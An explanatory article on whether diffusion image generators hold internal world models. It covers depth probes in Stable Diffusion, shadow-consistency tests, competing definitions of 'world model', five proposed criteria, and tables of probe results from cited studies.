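# Do Image Generators Have a World Model? The Evidence from Depth, Layout and Scene Errors

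## How image generators work and what the dispute is about

An image generator is a neural network that produces pictures, usually from a text prompt. Most of the ones whose insides researchers have studied are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images and make a new image by starting from noise and removing it in steps. People create 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools alone, according to the company's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). Image generators are trained mainly on flat pictures with captions, usually without being given distances, floor plans or the position of the sun, yet the pictures they produce look like views of solid places. The dispute is about what inside the network produces that look.

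Two findings support opposite sides of the dispute. In the first, *Beyond Surface Statistics* (Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2023) examined Stable Diffusion, a widely used open-source diffusion model, as it generated a picture of a hotel room in 15 steps. At step 5 the picture still looked like noise, but a simple formula applied to the network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, already showed which parts of the room were near and which were far. MiDaS, a separate network that estimates depth from ordinary pictures, failed on the unfinished image until step 11.

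The other finding is that finished pictures can contain shadows that a single sun could not cast together. For *Perspective (In)consistency of Paint by Text*, Farid (2022) prompted OpenAI's DALL·E 2 for "three cubes on a sidewalk photographed on a sunny day". A line from a point on a shadow through the matching point on the object leads to the light source, so under one sun all such lines in a picture should meet at one point. They did not in any of Farid's 25 pictures, although each cube's shadow looked plausible on its own.

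One explanation of how image generators work is that the network represents a scene, with objects at certain distances under a certain light, and then renders it, roughly as computer-graphics software does. The rival explanation is that it has learned how pictures tend to look, such as which textures appear side by side, that a dark patch usually touches the foot of a standing object, and that distant hills are pale. A network could produce a fairly convincing picture from these surface statistics without representing a scene.

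People who favour the first explanation point to the training data. Every photograph is a projection of a three-dimensional world, so a network trained on billions of them may have learned the world's spatial structure. *WorldAgents* (Erkoç, Dai and Nießner, 2026) starts from that hypothesis and concludes that image models do grasp 3-D worlds, because its system could build explorable scenes from the models' pictures. But some of the scenes' consistency comes from the system itself, which keeps a separate 3-D reconstruction, shows the generator that reconstruction from each new angle, and discards views that do not fit.

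Gabeur, Long and colleagues (2026) make a cleaner argument in *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners*. They mixed a small amount of computer-vision data into the training of Google's Nano Banana Pro, and the resulting model slightly beat Depth Anything 3, a specialist depth estimator, with an average accuracy score of 0.929 against 0.918 over four datasets. They reason that so little extra training can only have brought out what the generator already had. The result is good evidence that depth is easy to learn from the generator's internal features, but weaker evidence that the untuned generator relies on depth when it makes images, because the added data included depth examples from rendering engines.

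Sceptics point to errors in the pictures. Farid observed that these systems contain no explicit model of the 3-D scene, the lighting or the camera, and found that the geometry of DALL·E 2's pictures was mostly right within each part but wrong across the whole picture. Sarkar, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!*, accept that generators may encode depth and surface orientation, but argue that they cannot fully turn this into accurate perspective and shadows. Giroux, Hilliard and colleagues (2026), in *Shedding Light*, tested 16 generators from the past four years and found that newer ones were not clearly better at getting the direction of the light right. They suspect that training favours pleasing pictures over physically accurate ones. Even so, most of the models varied the light sensibly from one part of a room to another, which blending with nearby pixels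 alone would not explain.

The two camps are partly measuring different things, since one examines activations and the other examines finished pictures. A network could hold a rough description of a scene and render it badly, or it could hold only picture statistics, some of which happen to correlate with depth. Researchers also disagree about how much an internal state must do before it counts as a "world model".

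### From noise to picture

Training a diffusion model begins with damage. Take a real image x₀ and add random noise ε at a known strength σₜ, which gives xₜ = x₀ + σₜε. The network receives the noisy image and the noise level t, and has to output the noise. Training adjusts the network to make the average squared error small:

L = average of ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t)‖²

where ε̂ is the network's prediction. Distance and light appear nowhere in this formula. When the noise is faint, knowing how neighbouring pixels usually relate is enough to do well. When the noise is nearly total, the network has to fall back on broad regularities, such as that rooms have floors and that skies are at the top. Knowledge of scenes would lower the error, but so would any statistic that did the same job, which is why the training objective cannot settle the dispute by itself.

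Generation runs the process backwards. The program starts with pure noise, the network predicts the noise in it, and the program removes part of that noise. This cycle, called a denoising step, repeats many times. Because the same network runs at every step, researchers can look for the step at which a piece of information appears, as well as where in the network it appears.

Doing all this on raw pixels takes a lot of computation, so *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) first trains two networks: an encoder that compresses a picture and a decoder that restores it. The diffusion model then works only on the compressed version, called the latent. In Stable Diffusion, which follows this design, a 512 × 512 colour picture becomes a 64 × 64 grid with four numbers in each cell, or 16,384 numbers in place of 786,432. The grid keeps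 the arrangement of the picture, so its top-left cell corresponds to the picture's top-left corner. After the last denoising step, the decoder turns the latent into pixels in a single pass.

The denoising network in Stable Diffusion is a U-Net, which shrinks the grid in stages from 64 × 64 cells to 8 × 8 and then enlarges it again. Its layers move information between cells in two ways. One is convolution, which computes a cell's new values from a small neighbourhood, often 3 × 3. On the full grid that is 9 of 4,096 cells, so a single convolution cannot carry information from a lamp on the left to a shadow on the right. The information has to pass through many layers, or through the shrunken grid, where a 3 × 3 neighbourhood covers 9 of 64 cells.

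Self-attention has no such limit. Each cell produces a query, a key and a value, all of them lists of numbers. The layer compares a cell's query with the keys of every cell, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and gives the cell the weighted average of the values:

Attention = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V

Here Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values, d is the length of a query, and softmax turns match scores into weights. The lamp can now affect the shadow within one layer. This makes consistency across the whole image possible, but training won't necessarily teach the model to use these connections in a physically correct way. Chen and colleagues found depth harder to read from convolutional layers than from self-attention layers, and suggest that a layer needs the context of the whole image to encode depth.

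The prompt enters through cross-attention. A separate network, the text encoder, turns the words into vectors. The queries still come from the cells of the image, but the keys and values come from the text, so each cell takes in more from the words that match it best. The attention weights for a single word form a map over the image. *A-STAR* (2023), a paper on keeping the objects in a prompt apart, shows such maps for "cat" and "bird", and each highlights the region where that animal appears.

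Most systems add a further device, classifier-free guidance, to make the picture follow the prompt more closely. At every step the network runs once with the prompt c and once with an empty prompt ∅, and the program exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, write it as

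ε̃ = ε̂(xₜ, t, c) + ω · [ε̂(xₜ, t, c) − ε̂(xₜ, t, ∅)]

where ω sets the strength. Suppose the network predicts a noise value of 0.5 for one cell with the prompt and 0.4 without it. At ω = 7 the program uses 0.5 + 7 × 0.1 = 1.2. A finished picture is thus an amplified version of what the network predicted, and every step leaves two sets of activations for a researcher to choose between. Tinaz and colleagues concentrate on the set computed with the prompt.

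Newer generators keep the general scheme but rearrange these parts. *ImageTTS* (2026) describes FLUX.2 klein as using a language model, Qwen3, as its text encoder. A transformer, a network built around attention, replaces the U-Net and processes text and image together. It predicts a velocity (the direction in which to move the latent from noise towards a picture) rather than the noise itself. Outsiders can study such open models in detail, but Google has not disclosed the rendering model behind Nano Banana 2, as *Nano Banana 2 Ups Performance/Price* notes. So the most detailed evidence about what happens inside a generator comes largely from older open systems, especially Stable Diffusion.

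### One prompt, step by step

Tinaz and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion v1.4 the prompt "Several men walking on the dirt with palm trees in the background". The text encoder turns the sentence into vectors, and the program samples a random latent. The prompt does not specify where the men are, so a different latent can produce a different arrangement.

After the first denoising step, the network's activations already contain information about the layout of the final picture, even though its best estimate of that picture gives no visible clue to what is coming. Tinaz and colleagues passed these activations through a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a catalogue of thousands. They had already labelled each feature with the objects that tend to appear where it is active. Using only the features active in the first step,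 they could sketch where each object in the prompt would end up.

The remaining steps fill in the plan. Tinaz and colleagues edited activations at different moments and found that the composition can be changed early on but is fixed by the middle of the process, when edits can still alter the style. Near the end, edits affect only small details of texture, and then the decoder produces the pixels. An account based on surface statistics has to be compatible with the layout coming first and the surfaces last. It can be, because a rough two-dimensional arrangement of regions is also a regularity of pictures, and a plan of which region goes where need not include how far away anything is.

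### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small predictor that reads a property from activations. Suppose a network had only three activations for each cell of the grid, and a researcher wanted to know whether they carried distance. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Say that training on many labelled cells has produced the weights (2, 0, −1):

| Cell | Activations | Probe's reading |
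|---|---|---|
| Foot of the bed | (1, 5, 1) | 2×1 + 0×5 − 1×1 = 1 |
| Far wall | (3, 4, 1) | 2×3 + 0×4 − 1×1 = 5 |

The weights stay the same for every cell and every picture. If the readings match the distances in pictures the probe wasn't trained on, the activations contain information about distance that a weighted sum can extract. Real probes work the same way with more activations per cell, between 320 and 1,280 in the self-attention layers that Chen and colleagues probed.

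Because a probe has so many numbers to draw on, it may find a pattern that has little to do with what the network learned. Researchers usually check for this by training an identical probe on a copy of the network with random weights. If that probe does nearly as well, the original result is not evidence that the network learned the information. Even if it does much worse, the comparison shows only that the information is present in the trained network, which might compute it as a by-product and never use it to draw the picture.

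To test whether the network uses this information, researchers intervene by editing the activations during a run and checking whether the picture changes as predicted. In the toy network, the smallest edit that raises the reading for the foot of the bed from 1 to 5 adds (1.6, 0, −0.8), which gives (2.6, 5, 0.2) and a reading of 5.2 − 0.2 = 5. The researcher substitutes the new numbers and lets the denoising continue with the same prompt and starting noise. If the bed now appears farther back, the distance the probe reads affects the picture. If the picture stays the same, the probe had found something that the later computation doesn't use. Chen and colleagues used a similar method, adjusting real activations until their probe gave the altered layout they wanted. Interventions can also mislead, because an edit may change more than the intended property.

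### What "correct depth" means for an invented scene

Unlike a photographed hotel room, a generated one cannot be measured, so "correct depth" can only mean the depth of the depicted scene as a competent viewer would judge it. In practice, the depth estimates usually come from another network. Chen and colleagues got their depth labels by running MiDaS on the finished pictures, so the scores of their depth probes measure agreement with MiDaS.

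The scores describe the generator's more coherent work, because Chen and colleagues kept only 617 of the 1,000 images they generated. The images they left out included visibly corrupted ones and ones without depth, such as black-and-white comic art. This was reasonable, since MiDaS was trained on natural images and its labels for a garbled picture would mean little.

Depth of this kind is normally relative. A picture of a dolls' house and a picture of a real house can look the same, and a generator's depth map fixes neither the unit nor the zero point. In *Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?*, Di, Wang and Xie (2026) asked generators for depth maps of real photographs, and therefore fitted a scale and a shift before scoring. For example, if a map gives three points the values 1, 2 and 3 and the true distances are 3, 5 and 7 metres, doubling the values and adding one gives a perfect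 match. The score measures whether the order and proportions are right, but not absolute size.

Some pictures, including hand-drawn ones, depict no single consistent scene. *Toon3D* (2024), a method for reconstructing cartoon settings in three dimensions, has to warp the drawings to make them fit one structure. No position of the sun is correct for Farid's cubes, so a probe for light direction would have no right answer to find. Giroux and colleagues avoided this problem by starting from real photographs. They covered up the image of a grey ball that had stood in the room, had the generator paint a new one in its place, and compared the new ball's shading with the original's.

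## What would count as a world model

Some researchers use "world model" to mean a system that predicts the results of actions. Others use it to mean an internal description of the state of the world, even if nothing acts on it. Generating still images involves little prediction of the results of actions, but an image generator could contain a description of a scene. Whether it has a world model therefore depends partly on the definition.

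### Predicting the results of actions

The predictive sense belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by acting and receiving rewards. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, built such a model for a car-racing video game. One network compressed each frame of the game into 32 numbers. Another took those numbers, the driver's action and its own memory of earlier frames, and gave probabilities for the numbers of the next frame:

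P(zₜ₊₁ | aₜ, zₜ, hₜ)

Here z is the compressed frame, a the action and h the memory. Both networks learned from 10,000 runs of random driving, without the game's score. A small controller with 867 parameters then learned to steer using only z and h. It averaged 906 points over 100 tracks, where 900 counts as solving the game. With z alone, it averaged 632. For a different game, Ha and Schmidhuber trained the controller entirely inside the model's predictions and then moved it to the real game.

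The term has since come into wider use. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) calls it one of the most overloaded terms in AI and sorts systems by their output. Renderers produce pixels for people to view, simulators produce the state of a world in a form that programs can compute on, and planners produce actions. A renderer's city may look flawless from the air but prove inconsistent when someone tries to drive through it, whereas a simulator's geometry has to be consistent when inspected. World Labs counts Google's Nano Banana as a renderer and holds that renderers have no explicit understanding of three-dimensional structure.

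Sorting by output leaves open whether a renderer computes its pixels from an implicit description of the scene. The survey *Simulating the Visual World with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) assumes that video generators do. It treats a generator as a world model that updates a hidden state and a renderer that turns the state into frames, though it acknowledges that the state is only implicit in practice. Researchers can describe video generators this way without finding such a state inside one.

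A simulator-style test can be adapted to still images, even though they have no next frame. In *What-If World*, Cai, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that for driving and robotics, whether the output changes when the input changes matters more than whether a single video looks right. A researcher could test an image generator by changing the prompt to move a lamp from the left of a vase to the right. The shadow should change sides, and the vase should stay the same.

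### Representing a state

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) defines the term without referring to actions. Viégas and Wattenberg also worked on the hotel-room experiment with Stable Diffusion, one of the best-known pieces of evidence on whether image generators have a world model.

Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner. The world W is a living room. An observation function α, here a camera, turns the room into an input in X, and the network f turns the input into motor commands in Y. Cutting the network at a middle layer splits it into f₁, which computes the activations Z, and f₂, which computes the output from them. M is a floor plan that shows where the robot is. A modelling function φ₁ simplifies the real room to this plan, and a probe g reads the plan from the activations.

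```
X ──f₁──▶ Z ──f₂──▶ Y
▲         │         │
α         g         h
│         ▼         ▼
W ──φ₁──▶ M ──φ₂──▶ A
```

The activations contain a world model if the left half of this diagram commutes, which means that both routes from W to M give the same result:

φ₁ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α

The symbol ∘ means "apply the function on the right first". If the robot stands 2 metres from one wall and 3 from another, φ₁ gives (2, 3). The other route, through the camera image, the activations and the probe, should also give about (2, 3). The two routes should approximately agree wherever the robot stands.

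The equation alone is too easy to satisfy, because anyone could pick an arbitrary g and call whatever it computes the "model". Li and colleagues therefore require φ₁ and g to come from classes of simple functions chosen in advance. Usually g must be linear, as in an ordinary probe, while φ₁ can be any function that a person could readily understand.

Trivial cases still get through, so they add further conditions:

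- The model is *learned* if no equally simple function could read M directly from the input. This is harder to meet than it sounds. Tables of which words occur near which others already contain a roughly linear model of facts such as which capital belongs to which country, so a network fed on such tables may simply pass the model along.
- It is *emergent* if no equally simple function could read M from the output. If the network's task is to report the robot's position, it is no surprise that position appears in the layer before.
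- It is *causal* if it accounts for some aspect of the output. In the right half of the diagram, h picks out that aspect, A, for example whether the robot turns left or right. The model is causal if M predicts A through some function φ₂, so that h ∘ f₂ = φ₂ ∘ g. If M fixes the whole output, the model is *causally complete*, which Li and colleagues do not expect of large general systems.
- It is *local* if all this holds only for some states of the world. For general-purpose systems, they suspect that local models are the most anyone will find.

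During training, an image generator fits the diagram well enough: W is the scene in front of the photographer, α covers the camera, the compression and the added noise, and Y is the network's estimate of the noise. When the network makes a new picture, no scene exists beforehand, so W can only be the scene that the finished picture depicts. The "emergent" condition then matters a great deal. A probe might find which half of the coming picture will be brighter, but a weighted sum of the final pixels would also give that. Distance is a better target because estimating it from a picture normally takes a network such as MiDaS.

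### Recovering hidden variables

Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025), in *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, start from the process that generates the data. Hidden variables z, such as the positions of objects and of the sun, produce an observation x = ψ(z). A network has learned the world model if its internal representation Φ recovers those variables up to a simple transformation T:

Φ(x) = T(z)

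Data alone cannot identify the hidden variables. One can always transform them into independent variables that each follow a bell curve, rotate those into one another, and then reverse the transformation. The new variables have exactly the same distribution as the old ones, but each may mix, say, the sun's height with a chair's distance. A model built on these mixed variables fits the pictures equally well.

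Zhang and colleagues use the tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions to try to explain when a network would recover the hidden variables behind its data. They compare a "flat" solution, which maps data directly to an answer, with a "hierarchical" one, which recovers the hidden variables first. They prove that for a single task the flat solution is never more complex than the hierarchical one. When enough tasks depend on the same variables, the hierarchical solution can be simpler overall, because the network has to recover the variables only once. They also prove that recovering the variables helps with certain kinds of unfamiliar input.

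This is a plausible reason why a network trained on pictures might come to represent scenes, but the proofs don't closely match real generators. They treat every variable as a string of bits and measure complexity by the degree of a polynomial. They also assume that each observation comes from exactly one hidden state, which is false of photographs, since a dolls' house can look the same as a real house. And it isn't obvious whether removing noise counts as one task or many. The training formula is always the same, but removing faint grain from a photograph of a beach has little in common with making a kitchen out of near-total noise.

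### Information, use and the possibility of error

Philosophers of cognitive science ask the narrower question of when an internal state represents anything at all. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) turns each of three widely accepted conditions into an experiment on a neural network. First, the activations must carry information about a property, which a successful probe demonstrates. Second, the system must use this information for its task. A researcher tests this by reducing the information while leaving everything else in the activations alone, then checking whether the output gets worse. Third, the activations must be able to misrepresent the property.

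This last condition separates a representation from an effect. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe a frog with a neural state that is usually caused by flies and sometimes by bees. If the state stands for whatever causes it, it stands for "fly or bee" and is never mistaken. Calling the frog's response to a bee an error requires saying what the state's function is, which is usually explained by the evolution or learning that shaped it. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) similarly distinguishes information, which is always true, from representation, which can be false. A rock's warmth and a thermometer's reading both carry information about the temperature, but only the thermometer has the function of indicating it.

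The function of an image generator's internal states is debatable. Millière and Buckner note that training a language model to predict the next word does not seem likely to give its internal states the function of tracking the world. The same doubt applies to training an image generator to predict noise. Millière and Buckner discuss the reply that later training on human preferences can give the states this function if people reward factual accuracy. This reply is weaker for image generators if their training rewards pleasing pictures over accurate ones, as Giroux and colleagues suspect.

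Some philosophers would drop the condition about error. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts conditions close to Harding's on information and use, but argues that a test for representation need not mention error, because representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves.

Even so, the experiment that Harding attaches to it is useful for interpreting a bad picture, because the same error could arise in three ways. Suppose the prompt puts the sun on the left, but a cube's shadow also falls to the left, towards the sun. A probe for the direction the light comes from might read "right" at that cube, and an edit that changes the reading to "left" might repair the shadow. In that case the generator represented the direction of the light incorrectly. If the probe already reads "left", the fault probably lies in the later computation. If no probe can read the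 direction of light in any picture, the generator may not represent it at all.

### Five criteria

These accounts overlap enough to yield five criteria, though no single source proposes all of them and each has its critics.

A description of the scene should be **decodable**, meaning that a simple probe can read it from the activations. Both Li and colleagues and Harding require this. Researchers who judge world models purely by behaviour would not, since they would accept any system that always answers correctly, whatever its activations look like. The requirement also has a practical problem, because a linear probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form.

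It should be **non-trivial**, meaning that an equally simple probe could not get the same description from the input or the output. For example, if a user gives a generator a depth map and the generator follows it, the picture has depth, but the network did not have to compute that depth. This requirement combines the "learned" and "emergent" conditions of Li and colleagues. Harding's condition on information doesn't include it, and an engineer might not care about it either.

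The model's internal description of the scene should be **used**, so that changing it changes the picture in the way the description predicts. Harding, Millière and Buckner all require this, while Li and colleagues require it only for a causal world model. The criterion is hard to test because the result can depend on how the activations are edited. In *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) trained a network to predict what an observer would see of two discs moving on a plane, where each view was a single row of 128 pixels. Probes could read the discs' positions and speeds from the activations, but when the researchers edited the activations along the probes' directions to move a disc, the predicted view did not change as it should have. They then trained a separate function to map the discs' state to activations, and when they overwrote a layer with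 its output, the network predicted the correct view.

A failed edit therefore does not prove that the network does not use what the probe reads. The successful edit is ambiguous too, because someone could control the network by specifying a scene even if the network did not compute its own predictions from one. Brodjian and colleagues think that the network shifts its recent views along and refines them into the next one, without ever forming a single abstract record of where the discs are. They think their function worked by approximating the half-finished next view.

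A world model should be **consistent**, meaning that one scene determines perspective, light and occlusion (which objects hide which) together. Lowering the viewpoint, for instance, should also lower the horizon, make the floor look flatter and bring the table leg in front of the chair. World Labs demands something like this of simulators. Millière and Buckner raise global coherence as a possible extra requirement, but their minimal definition needs only a representation that preserves the structure of its subject and on which the system's success depends. Li and colleagues would probably not insist on consistency either, since they accept approximate models and models that explain only part of a network's behaviour.

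Consistency also means treating different descriptions of the same scene alike. Brodjian and colleagues cite a test by Vafa and others, which checks whether a model predicts the same futures from the same state, regardless of how it reached that state, and different futures from different states. For still images, the prompts "a red cube to the left of a blue one" and "a blue cube to the right of a red one" should produce the same range of arrangements.

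Last, the description should be **general** and hold for scenes unlike those in the training data. In *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model*, researchers tested video generators on simulated collisions. They expect a model that has learned the true law to extrapolate correctly to unseen scenarios. Li and colleagues agree that the argument is often really about whether good performance will carry over to new conditions, but their local models need not meet this criterion. It is hard to say how different a scene must be from the training data to count as new when the training set contains billions of pictures.

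### Four hard cases

Imaginary picture-makers with known workings show what each criterion contributes. The table gives rough verdicts.

| | Decodable | Non-trivial | Used | Consistent | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph lookup | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Collage-maker | roughly | no | no, but may seem so | only locally | partly |
| Painter with recipes | yes | yes | yes | where the recipes connect | where the recipes apply |
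| Ray tracer with a faulty light | yes | no | yes | except for light | yes |

A hypothetical lookup program stores a billion captioned photographs, each with a measured depth map in the same file, and returns the photograph whose caption best matches the prompt. Its pictures contain no scene errors because each one shows a real place. Depth can be decoded perfectly from the files, but only because someone stored it there, and deleting the depth maps would not change the output. Li and colleagues give a similar example, a program that predicts every position in noughts and crosses from a table of move sequences, and see little point in calling it a model of the game. The case is less clear if the prompt asks for a chair three metres away and the program searches the depth maps for one, because it then uses depth. However, it still cannot produce a scene that it has not stored.

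The collage-maker cuts photographs into scraps and fits them together so that each scrap matches its neighbours. It has no record of distance. A probe could still read rough distance from the scraps' catalogue numbers, because some scraps show nearby gravel and others show faint hills. This result is trivial, because the finished picture contains the same information. Testing whether the collage-maker uses distance can mislead more easily. Replacing a gravel scrap with a hill scrap changes the probe's reading from near to far and makes that part of the picture look farther away, as if the collage-maker had relied on distance. But the swap also changes the colour, the texture and everything else about the scrap. Harding therefore requires an edit to leave other properties unchanged, and an intervention on depth is convincing only to the extent that it does so.

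The painter has never thought about three-dimensional space but knows some rules. She draws a horizon, chooses a vanishing point, runs the edges of the floor towards it and makes things smaller the closer their feet are to the horizon. On level ground, her last rule is equivalent to knowing distances. Seen through a level camera at height H, a point on the ground at distance d lies

y = F·H/d

pixels below the horizon, where F is the camera's focal length in pixels. With H = 1.6 metres and F = 1,000, a person whose feet are 100 pixels below the horizon stands 16 metres away, and one whose feet are 200 pixels below stands 8 metres away. A probe for distance might therefore succeed by reading height in the picture, which is a two-dimensional quantity.

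The painter's use of a horizon is probably a world model in Li and colleagues' sense, at least a local one. The horizon is neither in the client's order nor a simple sum of the paint on the canvas, and if the painter moves it, the rest of the picture changes to match. Someone who thinks a world model must include a record of solid objects would disagree. The disagreement matters in practice only where the painter's rules no longer apply. On a hillside, for example, height in the picture no longer corresponds to distance in the same proportion, so a painter who had only the rule for flat ground would paint people at the wrong sizes.

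A ray tracer is a graphics program that stores a scene as coordinates and follows rays of light through it. If a bug made it use a different sun position for each object's shadow, its pictures would fail Farid's shadow test, as DALL·E 2's cubes did, even though the program contains an exact description of every object. A system can therefore draw wrong shadows and still have a nearly complete model of the scene. Millière and Buckner make the general point that poor performance need not mean a lack of competence, because something else may have interfered. Inspecting the program would also show what kind of bug it had. The program might store one sun position and misread it when drawing shadows, or it might store a separate position for each object, in which case its description of the scene is itself inconsistent.

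The ray tracer fails only one criterion outright, non-triviality, because a programmer typed in the scene. Yet it clearly has a scene model. Non-triviality matters for deciding what a network has learned, but much less for deciding whether a system has a model.

### Mixtures and partial answers

The training formula allows a network to predict pixels with or without an internal description of the scene. Researchers nonetheless often present world models and surface statistics as mutually exclusive explanations. Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2026), in *Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles?*, ask whether video models discover laws of physics or are "merely sophisticated pixel predictors". But a world model learned from pictures would also be a product of statistics. It would differ from surface statistics in how the network gets from input to output. In Zhang and colleagues'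 terms, the hierarchical solution passes through the hidden variables and the flat one does not, though both give the same answers on the training data.

A network can also combine a world model with rules of thumb, a possibility left out of any debate that allows only two answers. Li and colleagues think many networks may work this way, and they treat an approximate match to their definition as evidence for a world model that explains only part of a network's behaviour. An image generator might use a depth representation to place furniture but paint shadows by a rule of thumb, darkening whatever lies beside the foot of an object.

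We can say precisely what a system models even if it has only a partial world model. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, Melanie Mitchell describes a scale, proposed by the computer scientist Jacob Andreas, that orders models by the questions they can be used to answer. For the solar system, a lookup table holds fixed answers to fixed questions. A map also shows which planet is closest to the Sun, a clockwork orrery shows where the planets will be tomorrow, and a gravitational simulator shows what would happen if the Sun were heavier. A depth map of a generated room is a map in this sense, because it can show that the lamp is nearer than the bed, but not where the bed's shadow would fall if the lamp moved.

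It makes sense, then, to apply the criteria to one property at a time. Distance might meet all five in ordinary rooms but fail to generalise to mirrors, while the direction of light might be decodable around each object but inconsistent across the picture. Whether meeting every criterion would amount to understanding is a separate question. In *Beyond World Models*, Gupta and Pruthi (2026) use cases from the philosophy of science to question whether having a world model captures what people mean by understanding. A generator could model the positions of chairs very accurately without that bearing on the question.

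## Depth and layout read from a generator's activations

There is more evidence for decodability than for any other criterion. Researchers have read depth, surface orientation and object positions from several kinds of image generator. The best-known case is the hotel room experiment, and how much its scores mean depends partly on how the experiment was designed.

### The depth probe in Stable Diffusion

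Chen and colleagues generated 1,000 images with Stable Diffusion v1.4, using 15 denoising steps and a different prompt and starting noise for each. They dropped images that were corrupted, lacked depth, or were violent or sexual, and any in which their labelling network found no main object. They used 246 of the remaining 617 images to train the probes and 371 to test them.

They looked for depth in two forms. The coarse form separates the salient object, the thing that stands out most, from its background, using labels from TRACER, a network built for this task. The fine form is the depth map from MiDaS, which gives each pixel a value proportional to one divided by its distance. On that scale the gap between 1 and 2 metres is ten times the gap between 10 and 20 metres, so foreground errors count far more than background errors.

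The depth probe is a single weighted sum:

d̂ = Interp(W · a)

Here a is the activations of one self-attention layer at one step, W holds one weight per activation, and Interp enlarges the coarse grid of readings to 512 × 512 pixels. The probe for salient objects has two sets of weights, one for "object" and one for "background". Chen and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of 16 layers at each of the 15 steps. One of the best layers for depth has a 16 × 16 grid, so each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels, and its probe has only 1,280 weights. A probe that small can't work out depth from scratch, so the layer must already hold something close to depth.

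They scored the salient-object probe with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlap between two regions divided by the sum of their sizes. If the label covers 10 cells and the probe marks 8, of which 6 are right, the score is 2 × 6 / (10 + 8) = 0.67. A perfect match scores 1. For depth they used the root mean squared error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared error. A probe that is exactly right at three points and off by 1 at a fourth has an RMSE of √(1/4) = 0.5.

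| Source of the activations | Salient object (Dice, higher is better) | Depth (RMSE, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Denoising network, step 5 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Denoising network, step 15 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Same network with random weights, step 15 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Image decoder, step 5 | 0.15 | 0.96 |
| Image decoder, step 15 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

The depth error is not in metres, so 0.47 means little except against the randomised network's 0.95. The gap shows that training put depth information into the activations. It is less clear how much of the score reflects the particular scene. In most pictures near things are at the bottom and far things are higher up, and a probe could do fairly well using that pattern alone. Chen and colleagues argue that their images were too varied for the probes to have memorised where objects go, but they did not test a probe that received only each cell's position.

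The last two rows of the table test whether the latent itself contains depth that the denoising network merely passes along. Chen and colleagues probed a self-attention layer in the image decoder and found depth hard to read there, even at step 15, when the latent holds the whole finished picture. This is decent evidence that the denoising network does more than pass depth along. The evidence for salient objects is weaker, since a probe of the decoder found them fairly well once the picture was finished.

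### How early the layout appears

Most of the improvement came in the first five steps, after which the scores barely changed. In one example, the probe outlined the salient object at step 2. In the hotel room, the depth probe showed the layout at step 5, six steps before MiDaS did.

That comparison flatters the probe, because MiDaS was not built for noisy pictures. At every step the network's noise prediction also implies a guess at the finished picture, which one gets by subtracting the predicted noise:

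x̂₀ = xₜ − σₜε̂

Running MiDaS on this guess would have been a fairer test. *CAST* (2026), a paper on training diffusion models, reports such guesses for three newer generators (Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, FLUX.2-dev and Qwen-Image-2512), and they showed the main layout between 11% and 21% of the way through denoising. The probe showed the hotel room's layout at step 5 of 15, a third of the way through. The models and schedules differ, so the percentages don't carry over exactly, but Stable Diffusion's own guess may well have shown the layout by then too. If so, the early probe result would be evidence that the network settles the layout early, but not that it represents a layout its guess doesn't yet show.

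Tinaz and colleagues have better evidence of information that precedes any visible sign, because they looked at the first of 50 steps, when the guess is still a blur. Their sparse autoencoder computes its features z from the activations x at each cell and then rebuilds x from them:

z = TopK(ReLU(W₁(x − b))),  x̂ = W₂z + b

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and TopK keeps only the k largest. Training aims to make x̂ close to x, which requires no labels. To learn what the features represented, Tinaz and colleagues generated images from 40,000 prompts and had other networks name and outline the objects in them. They gave a feature an object's name if the area where it was active matched the object's outline closely enough. They measured the match by intersection over union (IoU), the overlap divided by the total area that either region covers, and set the threshold at 0.5. In the example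 with 10 and 8 cells, the overlap is 6 cells and the total area is 12, so the IoU is also 0.5.

Tinaz and colleagues then tried to predict where each noun in 5,000 new prompts would appear in the image. At the first step the average IoU was about 0.26, which for a single region corresponds to a Dice coefficient of 0.41. The prediction is therefore rough, and some of its accuracy may come from regularities such as dirt lying at the bottom of pictures. Accuracy had levelled off by the middle of the process. They think their labels were often less accurate than the late predictions, which would make the later scores too low.

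Composition comes before material and style even without many steps. *One-Step is Enough* (2024) used sparse autoencoders on SDXL Turbo, a generator compressed to need very few steps, and found the same order across the layers of the network instead of across steps.

### Real photographs and other properties

Labels from MiDaS or TRACER include those networks' mistakes. Zhan, Zheng and colleagues avoided this by using photographs with existing annotations in *A General Protocol to Probe Large Vision Models for 3D Physical Understanding* (2023). They added noise to a photograph, ran Stable Diffusion on it once, and averaged the activations within each of two marked regions. They then used a linear classifier to predict the answer to a yes-or-no question about the two regions from the difference between the averages. They chose the best layer and noise level on one set of photographs and tested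 on another.

Each score below is the chance that the classifier ranks a random "yes" pair above a random "no" pair, so random guessing would score 50%. VQGAN is an older generator that builds pictures from a learned vocabulary of image fragments.

| Question about regions A and B | Stable Diffusion | VQGAN |
|---|---|---|
| Is A farther away than B? | 99.6% | 91.8% |
| Are they on the same plane? | 96.3% | 81.3% |
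| Is one the shadow of the other? | 95.4% | 89.0% |
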